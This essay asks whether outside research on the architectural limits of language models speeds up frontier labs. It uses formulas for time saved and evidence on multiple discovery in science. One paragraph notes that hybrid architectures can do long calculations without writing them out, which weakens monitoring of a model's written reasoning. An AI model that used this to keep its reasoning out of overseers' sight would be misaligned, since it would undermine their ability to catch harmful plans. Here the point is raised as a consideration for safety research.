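# Is outside research on AI's architectural limits replaceable?

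## Architectural limits and the people who study them

Architectural limits are things that an AI system fails to do, or does very inefficiently, because of its design. University computer scientists, nonprofit institutes, AI safety researchers and the companies that make the systems all study them. Their publications range from mathematical proofs to blog posts. A company that learns why its models fail has a better chance of fixing them, so some people who worry about fast AI progress ask whether this work speeds it up. A common answer is that the leading companies would soon find the same limits themselves. The strength of that answer depends partly on how much of the research a developer could use and on who counts as an outsider.

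### How a language model processes text

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the numbers in those operations, called parameters, until the output fits a large set of examples. The architecture, which training does not change, specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and what it can store between steps.

Nearly all of today's large language models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the attention step scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one, then blends in information from those tokens, weighted by score. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs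 one new token, adds it to the text and runs again. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, credit the design's success to this direct access to earlier text. A model no longer had to compress everything into a single hidden state, and developers could train it in parallel and make it much larger.

This access requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to keep a record of every earlier token. A recurrent layer avoids both by carrying forward a fixed-size memory, which it updates as each token arrives. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that, at a length of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in their setting stores about 500 megabytes, while the recurrent layer they used stores about one megabyte.

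But a recurrent layer's fixed memory fills up. Suppose a computer program lists a few hundred ones and zeros and then looks up the 37th. An attention layer can retrieve that entry directly, but a recurrent layer can do so only if its memory still holds the whole list, since nothing indicated in advance which entry would be needed. Many recent models therefore use both types of layer.

### Small models first

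Much of the improvement in language models has come from scaling up, which means training larger networks on more text with more computing power. A full-size training run costs so much that developers try out changes on small models first. A new design's advantage can vary with the computing budget, so *ArchSpace* (2026) compares each proposed architecture with its baseline at five budgets, the largest a hundred times the smallest. Most ideas deserve only a cheap trial, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that, at small scale, a handful of changes accounted for most of the gains and many contributed little.

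Small tests can also mislead. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to poor tuning, meaning poor choices of training settings such as the learning rate. The team could see no regular relation between model size and performance when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Their smallest models, at 4 million parameters, trained in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so a university group can afford this kind of work.

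Outside researchers have more trouble paying for the experiments needed to find failures that appear only in large models. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* describes one such failure. The company's small hybrid models matched models with full attention in every layer on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning. An outsider with only a few processors would probably have published the favorable small-scale result.

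### What makes a limit architectural

An architectural bottleneck is a limit on capability or efficiency that comes from the architecture, not only from too little data or computing power. The list lookup is a clear example, because more training text would not have enlarged the recurrent model's memory. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on this task, the recurrent model answered correctly 83% of the time for lists of 64 entries and 68% for lists of 128, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer stayed near perfect.

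A shortage of data looks different. The same team fitted a formula to the error of transformers of various sizes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The last term is the part of the error due to limited text. For the transformer, β was about 0.21, which means that halving this term takes roughly 26 times as much text. That is a large increase, but the developer can make it without changing the design.

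Computing power limited a late training stage of Beam, a model from the company Reflection. For four weeks, Reflection trained the model on tasks by trial and error, using about 10,500 processors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's capabilities kept improving as the company added computing power, with no sign of a plateau.

Training skill is easier to overlook. Lourie and colleagues recall that an influential 2020 study advised developers to increase parameters much faster than training data, which left early language models under-trained. In 2022 another team found that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers had been getting less out of the transformer than it was capable of, and they could fix this by training it differently.

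These categories are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Parity, for example, is the task of saying whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Transformers are bad at it, and according to several theories, this is because of what the architecture can represent. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that small transformers failed to fit even their training examples. This suggests that the training process cannot find a solution, but it leaves open whether one exists.

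### Five kinds of limit result

A limit result is a published proof, experiment or diagnosis showing that an architecture fails at something, with or without a remedy. For convenience, the term here also covers informal speculation, since that is part of what people worry about. Some kinds give a developer much more to act on than others.

Parity was an early target of impossibility proofs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) recounts Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that, under certain assumptions about how smoothly the output responds to the input, an attention-based model cannot compute parity for strings of every length. The intuition is that flipping any one digit must flip the answer, while the influence of any one token shrinks as the string grows. A sound proof spares developers a futile attempt, and its assumptions show what they could change to get around the limit. For instance, many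 proofs about transformers cover only a single pass through the layers. They don't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought), which Kolaitis and Sengupta note makes transformers strictly more powerful.

These results depend on their assumptions, however. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) showed that no model whose running time grows more slowly than the square of the text's length can solve certain document-comparison problems once the input is large enough. The proof assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that for a basic family of logic puzzles no method does substantially better than trying every answer. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the conjecture, as Chukhin (2026) reports in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. The theorem is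 still true as a conditional statement, but it no longer establishes the limit because its assumption is false. Someone may be able to prove the limit from a related conjecture that remains open.

Even with sound premises, a proof about an idealized transformer may be a poor guide to a real one. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with experiments on 19 tasks. The best theory matched what small transformers learned on 16 tasks, and the two most permissive theories matched it on 10. Predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success, but they were not always correct. The best theory ruled out a simple lookup task that small transformers learned.

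An experiment can show that a model fails without showing why. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained to compute parity on short strings did not generalize to longer ones. Such a result gives a developer a warning and a test to improve against. When MiniMax measured a weakness in its hybrid's reasoning, it built a test for it that needed little compute and adjusted the model until the scores seemed to match. It then admitted that it did not know whether the test would still track real performance at a larger scale.

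Some research diagnoses the cause of a limit. For some time, recurrent models predicted text slightly less well than transformers, but that fact alone didn't suggest a fix. Arora and colleagues then argued that most of the gap came from recall, the retrieval of something stated earlier in the text. That is far more useful because it suggests a specific change, which is to put back a few attention layers. Work on attention sinks, the heavy weight that transformers place on a text's opening tokens, also diagnoses a cause. A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. A developer who believes transformers fail at parity because they can't represent it will redesign the network, when the experiments suggest looking at the training.

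Diagnoses that come with a remedy leave developers the least to do. One concerns state tracking, the ability to follow a long series of changes. Grazzi and colleagues found in 2025 that certain recurrent layers could blend two stored items but not swap them, and that doubling a single term in the update formula made swaps possible. A developer can copy that change in minutes, but publishing a fix this easy does not ensure that developers use it. Merrill and colleagues adopted it, but they point out that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, all from Chinese developers, used the same type of layer without it.

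**Informal speculation.** Essays and social media posts often claim, for example, that language models lack long-term memory or cannot keep learning after training. These claims come with no test or mechanism, and a researcher at a large company has probably heard dozens of them. Their content offers developers very little. Any effect they have is on which problems people choose to work on.

### Who counts as outside

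A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Outside research is work done and published by people the lab does not employ, so what counts as outside depends on the lab. For example, Google's researchers were outsiders to OpenAI when they introduced the transformer.

Several of the papers above are hard to classify as either outside or company research. Awni Altabaa is at Yale but did part of the work on transformer theories as an intern at Microsoft Research, where both coauthors work. In such a case, the host company presumably knows the findings well before the public does. The study of small-scale experiments is a joint paper by Meta and New York University, so it makes little sense to ask which part Meta would have written alone.

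Nonprofit institutes count as outside researchers by any definition, though not all of them are small. The Allen Institute for AI, which led the Olmo Hybrid project with university partners, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on as many as 6 trillion tokens, enough to test an architecture at a size most academics can't. Reflection and MiniMax are also outside the frontier labs, but they sell or plan to sell their own models and have commercial reasons to fix whatever limits they find.

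A doctoral student may publish a result on an architectural limit and take a job at a lab the following year, bringing practical knowledge and experience of failed attempts that the paper left out. The simplest rule is to classify a paper by where its authors worked when they did the research, and to treat joint papers as mixed. This rule will misclassify some cases. It also leaves out the help a lab gets by hiring the author, which the lab would have received even if the paper had never been published.

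### Why faster progress is in dispute

Acceleration is how much earlier AI as a whole reaches a given level of capability because of some contribution. People who expect very capable AI to be dangerous, and who think the methods for controlling it are not ready, consider acceleration harmful because each month of it leaves safety researchers and governments one month less to prepare. Others consider delay harmful because it postpones better medicines and cheaper expertise. Some also doubt that speed affects the danger much, or would rather see a careful developer move fast than a careless one get ahead.

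Even people who want slower progress have reasons to want limits understood. A government deciding how urgently to act needs some idea of whether current designs will stall, and good measurements can help. For example, the formula that Merrill and colleagues fitted on models of up to about a billion parameters predicted the error of a 32-billion-parameter transformer to within 2%. But the formula predicts only average error. Results on architectural limits can help predict which abilities a model will have.

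Safety researchers have a more specific use for these results. If a transformer cannot carry out a long sequential calculation in a single pass, it has to write the steps down, where a person or another program can read them. That gives some reason to expect that monitoring a model's written reasoning will catch a plan that takes many steps to work out. The reason is weaker for hybrids, which can do more of this calculation without writing anything. The theorem that explains this difference is useful to anyone who relies on such monitoring, but it is also an argument for building hybrids.

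## The argument that labs would get there anyway

Frontier labs have more researchers, more computing power and closer access to the best models than anyone outside, which is why people expect them to find architectural limits without help. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Labs already know about the limit or will find it themselves.
2. They will find it soon.
3. Noticing a limit is cheap compared with fixing it at scale.
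4. Publication affects progress only by telling labs something sooner.

There are two arguments that outside research on architectural limits does little to speed up AI progress. The first combines three claims: labs will find the limit, they will find it soon, and publication only means they learn of it earlier. The second relies on the cost of fixing the limit and leaves open whether labs would have found it, but it still needs the claim about publication.

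### How the premises fit together

The argument turns on time saved, which means how much earlier a lab has a usable result because outsiders published. Let P be the date on which outsiders publish a limit, and K the later date on which the lab would have found it alone. The lab also needs free researchers and processors before it can start on a repair. Call the date when it has them R. If the repair takes equally long either way, its length cancels out, and the time saved is

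S = max(K, R) − max(P, R)

where "max" means the later of the two dates.

Suppose outsiders publish in January and the lab would have found the limit in July. If its engineers are free to work on it right away, publication saves six months. If they are busy with other work until the following January, publication saves nothing, because the lab would have found the limit by then anyway.

Publishing a limit can save a lab at most the time between publication (P) and the date the lab would have found the limit itself (K). The argument that labs would get there anyway therefore has to show that they would get there soon. A lab that is certain to find a limit, but only in five years, could gain up to five years from reading about it today.

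For limits that labs have missed, the argument is that an outsider who points out a failure has done the easy part, and the lab still has to do nearly all the work of fixing it. That may be true, but a test that takes an afternoon can go undone for three years because nobody thinks of it, and publication could then bring the fix forward by most of those three years. The argument succeeds only if the lab has such a backlog that it would have noticed the limit itself by the time anyone was free to fix it. This is more likely if the limit is easy to notice, but not guaranteed.

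The formula doesn't account for publications that also shorten the repair. The paper that diagnosed the state-tracking failure also gave a one-term fix, so a lab that read it had no expensive repair left to discover. The cost of repairs is therefore a good defense only of papers that report a failure without a working fix.

Either way, the argument assumes that publication matters only because it makes results known sooner. But a paper might also change what other researchers choose to work on, make a neglected approach respectable, or reach a small company that couldn't have done the research itself. It could have these effects even if every frontier lab had known its contents for years, in which case S would be zero.

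Each premise needs different evidence. Cases in which a lab and an outside group independently made the same discovery can show whether labs find limits themselves. Dates show how far apart the discoveries were, although a lab may have known about a limit before its first paper on the subject. Developers' own accounts, such as MiniMax's, are the best sources on the cost of repairs. To test the premise about publication, one can trace how a paper influenced smaller developers and the choices of researchers who already knew its contents.

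### Who makes the argument

The boldest version of this argument appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. The writer presented it as an extreme position and then argued against it. On this view, the labs' internal research is well ahead of anything public, and they have already tested any idea an outsider could have or assigned a team to it. The outsider's theory is also, on this view, probably wrong, and hardly anyone will read it. A single useful paper that surprised a lab would refute the claim that labs already know everything, but if the claim were true, it would not matter how fast they discover limits or how much repairs cost.

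Serious defenders of publication make a weaker argument. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay from 2023, supports releasing information about the abilities and limits of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Its author had encouraged the creation of ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The essay concedes that a better understanding of limitations could help researchers make faster progress, but expects the effect to be small. The people who push progress hardest already work with the models, so they would learn little from a published account. In the author's view, recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and better efficiency, and had not depended much on detailed knowledge of models' weaknesses. The author also notes that many other things affect the pace of AI,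 from chips to the supply of engineers, and that the people most worried about acceleration tend to credit each one with so much influence that the total far exceeds 100%.

The essay's best example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. According to the essay, people at OpenAI discussed the method before the company had trained GPT-3, and others came up with it independently several times within two months of the model's release. This history fits the argument. The method was slow to spread, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because it did not yet work very well, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. But chain of thought was unusually easy to discover, which made it more likely that several people would think of it at once. Anyone with access could try it by typing a different request, whereas a new kind of layer takes some mathematics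 and a training run.

The same essay also suggests that some of the time gained now is lost later. If developers make an easy improvement early, they can't make it later, when they would have had more money to look for it. The author guesses that half of each day gained by improving agents now is lost later, and considers anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable. On the central guess, a result that brought AI as a whole forward by ten days would leave it five days ahead in the end. The author expects some later loss from all software progress, and more in areas that have had little investment. That would also reduce the acceleration from limit results, but the figure is a guess about agents in 2023 and may not apply to architectures.

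A commenter on *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* makes the argument from personal experience. Ruthenis had hesitated to explain why language models might fall short, in case the labs responded by looking for new ideas. The commenter had felt the same reluctance about suggesting improvements to these models, but found that all of these suggestions were already in the research literature and that developers seemed to recognize their importance.

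None of this shows what the labs know. Tan (2026), in *Writing*, suspects that they hold an "internal warehouse" of alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) that they can't publish because it is too close to their training secrets. If labs hold back even safety research, they presumably hold back findings about their architectures too. That makes it more likely that they know about any given limit, but hard to check whether they do, because a lab that found a limit and kept quiet looks the same from outside as a lab that missed it.

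### What secrecy does to judgment

In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023), who once favored secrecy, makes the fullest case for thinking that other people already have one's ideas. Beren criticizes people who worry about AI risk for habitually treating new ideas as infohazards, or information too dangerous to spread. Someone who keeps an idea secret gets no criticism of it and may never learn that it is old or wrong. They also have little reason to check, because a proper literature search is tedious and seems pointless if they don't intend to pursue the idea. Beren recalls many cases in which people called an idea extremely hazardous but, when they finally revealed it, had reinvented something that had been public for years, with mixed results.

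Social rewards make this worse. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea looks clever and responsible, and nobody can challenge the claim without seeing the idea. Beren compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset.

Research on making AI more capable, by contrast, seems to Beren fairly close to an efficient market. Many people work on it and experiments give them quick feedback, so somebody has already tried most simple ideas. Failures are hard to publish, so an apparent gap in the literature is often an idea that a doctoral student tried and abandoned. Outsiders who feel sure they have found something new should therefore be less confident.

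This is one person's experience, and Beren could judge only the ideas that people eventually shared. People with very powerful ideas had the most reason to keep them secret. An idea can also sit in the literature for years without any lab taking it up.

Beren does not oppose all secrecy, and would want a researcher to keep quiet about, say, a new technique that made training a hundred times faster. But to call an idea hazardous, people should have strong empirical evidence on four points:

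- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.
- It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
- The machine learning community does not already know it.
- There is no reason to expect it to affect safety and capabilities differently, as when an idea has no bearing on safety at all.

Few limit results would meet these conditions. An impossibility proof does not improve any model by itself, and outsiders can rarely afford tests at scale. Many limit results also have some use for safety, such as showing which calculations a model has to write down.

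The requirement that the idea work at scale is the most doubtful. A researcher would have to do much of the dangerous work to justify suspecting that an idea was dangerous. An idea would also count as safe if it did nothing impressive until other pieces were in place. Neural networks did worse than simpler methods on many tasks for years, until large datasets and fast processors became available. Someone applying Beren's conditions in the 1990s would have had no grounds for calling neural networks hazardous.

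Beren also argues that a large network of people in universities and companies, rather than a few geniuses, produced most of the advances in machine learning. If only the experts of 2012 had been able to read new results, progress would have been far slower. So outside research as a whole has mattered a great deal, even if the field could have done without almost any single paper. A researcher deciding about one result can reasonably take everyone else's work as given, but a funder or a whole community of safety researchers can't, because its decision may cover hundreds of results.

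### Only correct ideas matter

People who publish a theory about AI's limits hope to be right and have some influence, so they should decide whether to publish based on what would happen if they succeed. Defenders of publication sometimes add that any particular theory is probably wrong and will probably go unread, so it can't do much harm. This defense is weak because such a theory can't do much good either.

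To put the objection in arithmetic terms, suppose a theory has probability p of being right, and publishing it does harm h and good b if it is. The expected harm is ph and the expected good is pb, so a small p shrinks both by the same factor and doesn't change which is larger.

Authors are also poor judges of how many people will read them. The LessWrong writer who set out the bold version of the argument expected hardly anyone to read their earlier post on the limits of language models, but readers voted it up to a score of about 400. Language models can now search large amounts of text for overlooked ideas, so an obscure post is less likely to stay unnoticed than it was.

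The best answer is to keep the premises but drop the excuse. The premises concern correct results, and a correct theory saves a lab no time if the lab has already had it for two years, however many people read it.

The arithmetic also leaves out two benefits. Publishing a wrong idea can be useful because someone may point out the mistake. If publishing a wrong idea is worth f, the expected good becomes pb + (1 − p)f, and a low chance of being right no longer cancels out. A correct idea can also influence people outside the labs. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* predicts that published findings will inform outsiders most, because people who work with the models already have a good sense of what the models can do. A paper could therefore change a regulator's mind even if the labs learn nothing from it.

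This answers only part of the objection. When a paper changes a lab's plans, the lab either hadn't known about the limit or hadn't acted on it. So even if labs already know 99 out of every 100 correct results that outsiders publish, most of the harm could come from the one they don't know. Suppose that 99 papers each save a lab one day and one paper saves it a year. The average is less than five days per paper, but that single paper accounts for almost four-fifths of the total. Most results about limits can therefore add little even when their combined effect is large, and a researcher can't always tell in advance which paper will be the exception.

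### What dissenters might know

People who want AI progress to slow down generally think the labs are making a mistake. If they are right, they believe something true about AI that the labs don't, presumably because they better understand how AI systems, or minds in general, work. That understanding should lead to better ideas about building AI as well as about its dangers, so they should expect some people on their own side to have useful ideas that the labs haven't had. It would be odd for them to trust their own judgment over the labs' on whether AI threatens humanity but assume the labs have thought of everything in engineering.

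The weak step is drawing conclusions about engineering from disagreements about risk. A dissenter may agree entirely with a lab on the technical questions but disagree about how much danger is acceptable, or whether governments could enforce a slowdown. Some people inside the labs may even agree with the dissenters but carry on because they expect competitors to do so anyway. In such cases, we can't infer from the mistake, if it is one, who understands neural networks better.

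Beren's less polite reply to the objection compares people who avoid capabilities research on principle to socialist intellectuals who all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to pursue them. Studying capitalism's evils might conceivably have taught the intellectuals how to get rich, but there is little reason to believe it without evidence. Plausible ideas are easy to come by, and people learn which ones work by testing them. Those who avoid capabilities research don't get that practice.

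A mistaken claim about limits can slow progress if a developer acts on it. Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that language models were approaching a plateau and would not lead to artificial general intelligence. By the time of Ruthenis's later Shortform posts, an OpenAI model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize. Ruthenis regards that result as a laborious construction from known pieces and still expects a different kind of AI to be necessary. But a lab that believed in the plateau in March 2025 would have had less reason to build the model that solved the problem.

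The comparison with untested business ideas fits people who only theorize, but not the researchers who traced recurrent models' weakness to recall or those who found the state-tracking fix, because they trained models and measured the results. Comparing dates would show whether they were ahead of the labs, whatever their opinions about risk.

Ruthenis hesitated for fear that labs confident of being on the right track might lose that confidence and start looking for something new. Their researchers have certainly heard that language models may fall short, but on this view they don't believe it, or don't believe it strongly enough to change their plans. If so, K, the date when a lab would have found the limit alone, should be the date when it would have taken the limit seriously enough to act. That could be years after its researchers first heard of the limit.

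## How to measure replaceability

An author deciding whether to publish can't know K, the date on which a lab would have found the limit alone, but can guess how likely the lab is to find it in any given month. Instead of assuming that "they would find it anyway", the author can use those guesses to calculate the expected time saved, which is an average over the possible values of K, weighted by their probability.

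### Expected time saved

The estimate needs four inputs:

- p is the chance that the lab already knows about the limit and takes it seriously.
- a is the chance that a lab that doesn't know will act on the publication.
- m is the mean time until a lab that doesn't know would find the result itself.
- d is the delay between publication and the date when the lab can use the published result.

The delay d includes the time spent waiting for engineers to become available and implementing a paper in the lab's own software. It excludes repairs the lab would have to make in either case.

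Let T be the time the lab would need to find the result alone. If T is shorter than d, publication saves nothing. If T is longer, publication saves T − d. The simplest assumption is that a lab that hasn't found the result has the same chance of finding it every month, which means that T follows an exponential distribution. The chance that the lab is still searching at time d is then e^(−d/m). Its past failures don't change its prospects, so a lab still searching at that point needs another m months on average. Multiplying these together gives

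Expected time saved = (1 − p) × a × m × e^(−d/m)

Suppose p = 0.6, a = 0.2, m = 12 months and d = 6 months. The expected time saved is 0.4 × 0.2 × 12 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.6 months. It rises to about 2.4 months if the lab would have needed 36 months on average, and falls to about one day if the lab would have needed only three months. Tripling m from 12 to 36 roughly quadruples the time saved because a slower lab has more time to save and is less likely to reach the finding before the paper becomes usable.

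Most of the discount in this example comes from the two probabilities. If it were certain that the lab didn't know and would act, publication would save more than seven months even with m at 12.

Multiplying averages can mislead when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be attentive or dismissive. An attentive lab would find the limit in 6 months on average and has a 40% chance of acting on a paper. A dismissive lab would take 66 months and never acts on outside papers. The averages are still a = 0.2 and m = 36, so the formula gives 2.4 months. The correct answer is about five days, because only an attentive lab might act, and it would have found the limit soon anyway. The formula can also underestimate the time saved, since labs may be both far from discovering a limit that nobody suspected and eager to respond to a paper on it.

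The constant monthly chance is another simplification. Clancy's research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that a missed discovery may become easier to make as people fill in the knowledge around it, or less likely as the field moves on. If labs abandon an architecture, they may never find its remaining limits. T is then very long, but publishing those limits saves nothing of value.

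### From time saved to acceleration

Fixing an architectural limit 2.4 months early speeds up a lab's overall progress by less than 2.4 months, because much of that progress comes from larger training runs and better data, which continue in the meantime. The estimated acceleration is the time saved multiplied by the share of overall progress that depends on fixing the limit. If that share is 5%, the acceleration is less than four days.

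The share is zero if some other obstacle would hold back the same capabilities for longer, and it approaches one only if almost everything depends on the fix. Nobody can measure it in advance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a handful of changes accounted for most of the gains at small scale, so the share is probably negligible for most limits and substantial for a few.

The number of labs matters too. AI as a whole reaches a new level when the first lab does, so helping a lab that is behind may not move that date. Suppose three labs search independently, each with p = 0.6, a = 0.2, m = 36 and d = 6. There is a 6.4% chance (0.4³) that none of them already knows the result and about a 49% chance that at least one acts on the paper. Without the paper, the first lab to find the result would take 12 months on average. Publication then brings forward the first use of the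 result by about a week on average, compared with 2.4 months for a single lab. But labs hire from the same doctoral programs and read the same papers, so they probably share blind spots, which would make the time saved longer than a week.

People who write about information hazards make a similar judgment without numbers. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, summarizes a scheme for judging ideas by their potency and counterfactual rarity. Potency is how large an effect the information could have. Counterfactual rarity is how few other people already have it or will soon have it anyway. An idea is rarer if it requires specialized knowledge, if it is counterintuitive or if few people have an incentive to look for it. Under the scheme, people can share information of low potency freely. If information is potent but not rare, they should control what others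 do with it. They should consider restricting the information itself only if it is both potent and rare.

In the formula, rarity corresponds to a low p and a long m, while potency roughly corresponds to the share of progress that waits on the limit. The scheme has no separate place for a, the chance that someone acts, though Nonlinear does warn against assuming that people know something in practice because they could look it up. For example, poisoning Tylenol capsules had long been possible, but several people attempted it once it had been publicized. Nonlinear also suggests that an idea that took a non-expert one day is probably obvious to experts. A commenter adds that the experts may have agreed to keep quiet about it, and in either case p would be high.

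### One silent author or a silent field

So far, the formula compares publication with a world in which no outsider ever publishes the result. An author with one paper faces a different choice, because another outsider may publish the same thing a few months later. Let u be the mean time until that happens, again with a constant monthly chance. If the lab would act on either paper, the first author's silence delays it only until the second paper appears or the lab finds the result itself, whichever comes first. The expected delay is

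(1 − p) × a × e^(−d/m) × mu/(m + u)

If m is 36 months and u is 6 months, one author's silence delays the lab by about 0.35 months, or 11 days. If every outsider stayed silent, the delay would be the full 2.4 months. The paper is therefore mostly replaceable, even though outside research as a whole is not.

A community of worried researchers falls in between. Suppose half of the rival papers would come from AI safety researchers and half from academics who don't share their concerns. If all the safety researchers agreed not to publish, the mean wait for someone else's paper would double from 6 months to 12.

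| Who stays silent | Expected delay to the lab |
|---|---|
| One author | 0.35 months |
| All safety researchers | 0.6 months |
| All outsiders | 2.4 months |

In this example, the agreement achieves less than twice as much as one author acting alone, because the other academics keep publishing. It would achieve far more on a topic that only safety researchers study.

The value of one author's silence also depends on how many others are still working on the problem. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if funders supported only one or two groups to avoid duplication, the discovery might no longer be inevitable,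 at least for a while. In the formula, every researcher who drops out makes u longer, so the next one's silence has a greater effect. An author can reasonably say that someone else will publish when fifty people are working on the problem, but not when only two are left.

Merton also argued that repeat discoveries can be useful. Scientists often overlook a published finding until someone makes it again, and several independent versions are more likely to be noticed. The calculation assumed that a lab that ignored one paper would also ignore the other. If each paper instead has an independent 20% chance of prompting action, five papers together have a 67% chance. If all five appeared at about the same time, the field's effect would rise from 2.4 months to about eight. The fifth paper on a limit could then be the one that prompts a lab to act, even though it contained nothing new.

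### How often scientists duplicate one another

The idea that discoveries don't depend on particular people is much older than AI. Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Merton went further in a 1961 paper, arguing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that appear to have only one discoverer, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which quotes the paper at length.

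Merton's evidence included the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish. Many of his discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them independently. This is close to the case of the silent author and shows that replacement happens, but a historian would need the dates to say how much time was lost because of his silence.

As Clancy points out, a list of coincidences also can't show how common they are, because its compilers didn't start from a representative set of discoveries. Surveys give better estimates. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had anticipated their work. About 63% said it had happened at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk per project was about 2.5%.

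Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, offers better data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, where researchers deposit a structure before publishing it. The database usually keeps the deposit hidden for two to six months. If a second team deposits a structure of the same or a very similar protein in that time, it can't have learned the answer from the first team's entry. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

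In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited nearly identical models of an enzyme complex one week apart. The Irvine model became public in June 2013 and the Leiden model in August. If the Irvine team had not released its model, other biologists would have waited two more months for one.

To estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped a project, Clancy treats a 2–3% risk of being scooped as the yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery. At that rate, 54–67% of dropped results would still be undiscovered after 20 years, and m would be between 33 and 50 years. For important ideas, Clancy considers a yearly chance of 10% plausible, which would make m about nine and a half years and leave 12% of them undiscovered after 20 years.

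These figures probably make rediscovery look slower than it is. The 3% scoop risk that Hill and Stein report covers only the period between submission and publication. If that period lasts four months, the yearly risk is nearly 9%, and only about 16% of dropped results would still be missing after 20 years. Their main count also leaves out rivals who had begun experiments but not yet deposited a structure.

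Even so, the illustrative values of m for a frontier lab look short by comparison. An m of 12 months implies a 63% chance of discovery within a year, and an m of 36 months implies 28%. Anyone who says that labs will soon find a given limit is therefore claiming that labs duplicate results several times faster than ordinary scientists do. That could be true, because many people at the labs work on a few similar architectures, and a small language model takes far less time to test than a protein structure, which typically takes one to two years from data collection to deposit.

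The average also hides large differences between ideas. In the main data that Clancy describes, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins involved in races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found a similar pattern in four datasets, including Merton's 264 cases and another researcher's collection of 1,434. A few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than would be likely if every discovery had the same expected number.

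Clancy concludes that ideas are most replaceable when people can see in advance that they will be important. The cost of processing long texts is an obvious problem for any AI company, so many engineers look for its causes. Few people look for a limit whose importance becomes clear only after someone describes it, but such a limit may hold back just as much progress. Publication matters most for these limits, because m is long and a large share of progress depends on finding them.

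### Why coincidences are hard to count

Lists of simultaneous discoveries can exaggerate replaceability because people disagree about what counts as the same discovery. INSEAD Knowledge recounts that critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about this. Modern methods have the same problem. Li and colleagues looked for multiple discoveries by grouping influential papers that had displaced the same earlier work, as measured by later citations. One of their examples is the double-helix model of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) also counts cases in which the same authors spread one breakthrough over several papers, even though such cases don't show whether anyone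 else would have made it.

Researchers who make the same discovery independently may still depend on the same earlier publication. If two labs find a limit within a month of each other because both read a university group's paper on a related failure, each lab's work is replaceable, but the university group's paper may not be. Most simultaneous discoveries in science happen this way, because the discoverers share a literature.

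Other biases make replaceability look too low. Once a result is public, competent people stop trying to find it, and many who were close abandon their projects without publishing. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes Merton's view that discoveries with one discoverer are "forestalled multiples", which someone else would have made if the first person hadn't. Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) searches for pairs of papers that other authors repeatedly cite together. It found 10,927 pairs among PubMed's 29.3 million papers, but its method misses any rival who gave up or whom later authors ignored. Hill and Stein recover some of these cases because their database includes finished structures that never appeared in a journal. The problem is worse for AI because the labs are secretive.

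Merton took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence that competitors were close behind. Hill and Stein's survey of 822 structural biologists gives a reason to doubt this. On average, respondents put the chance that a competitor would scoop a paper between submission and publication at 27%, nine times the actual rate of 3%. An AI researcher's feeling that a lab must already have the same idea may be no more reliable.

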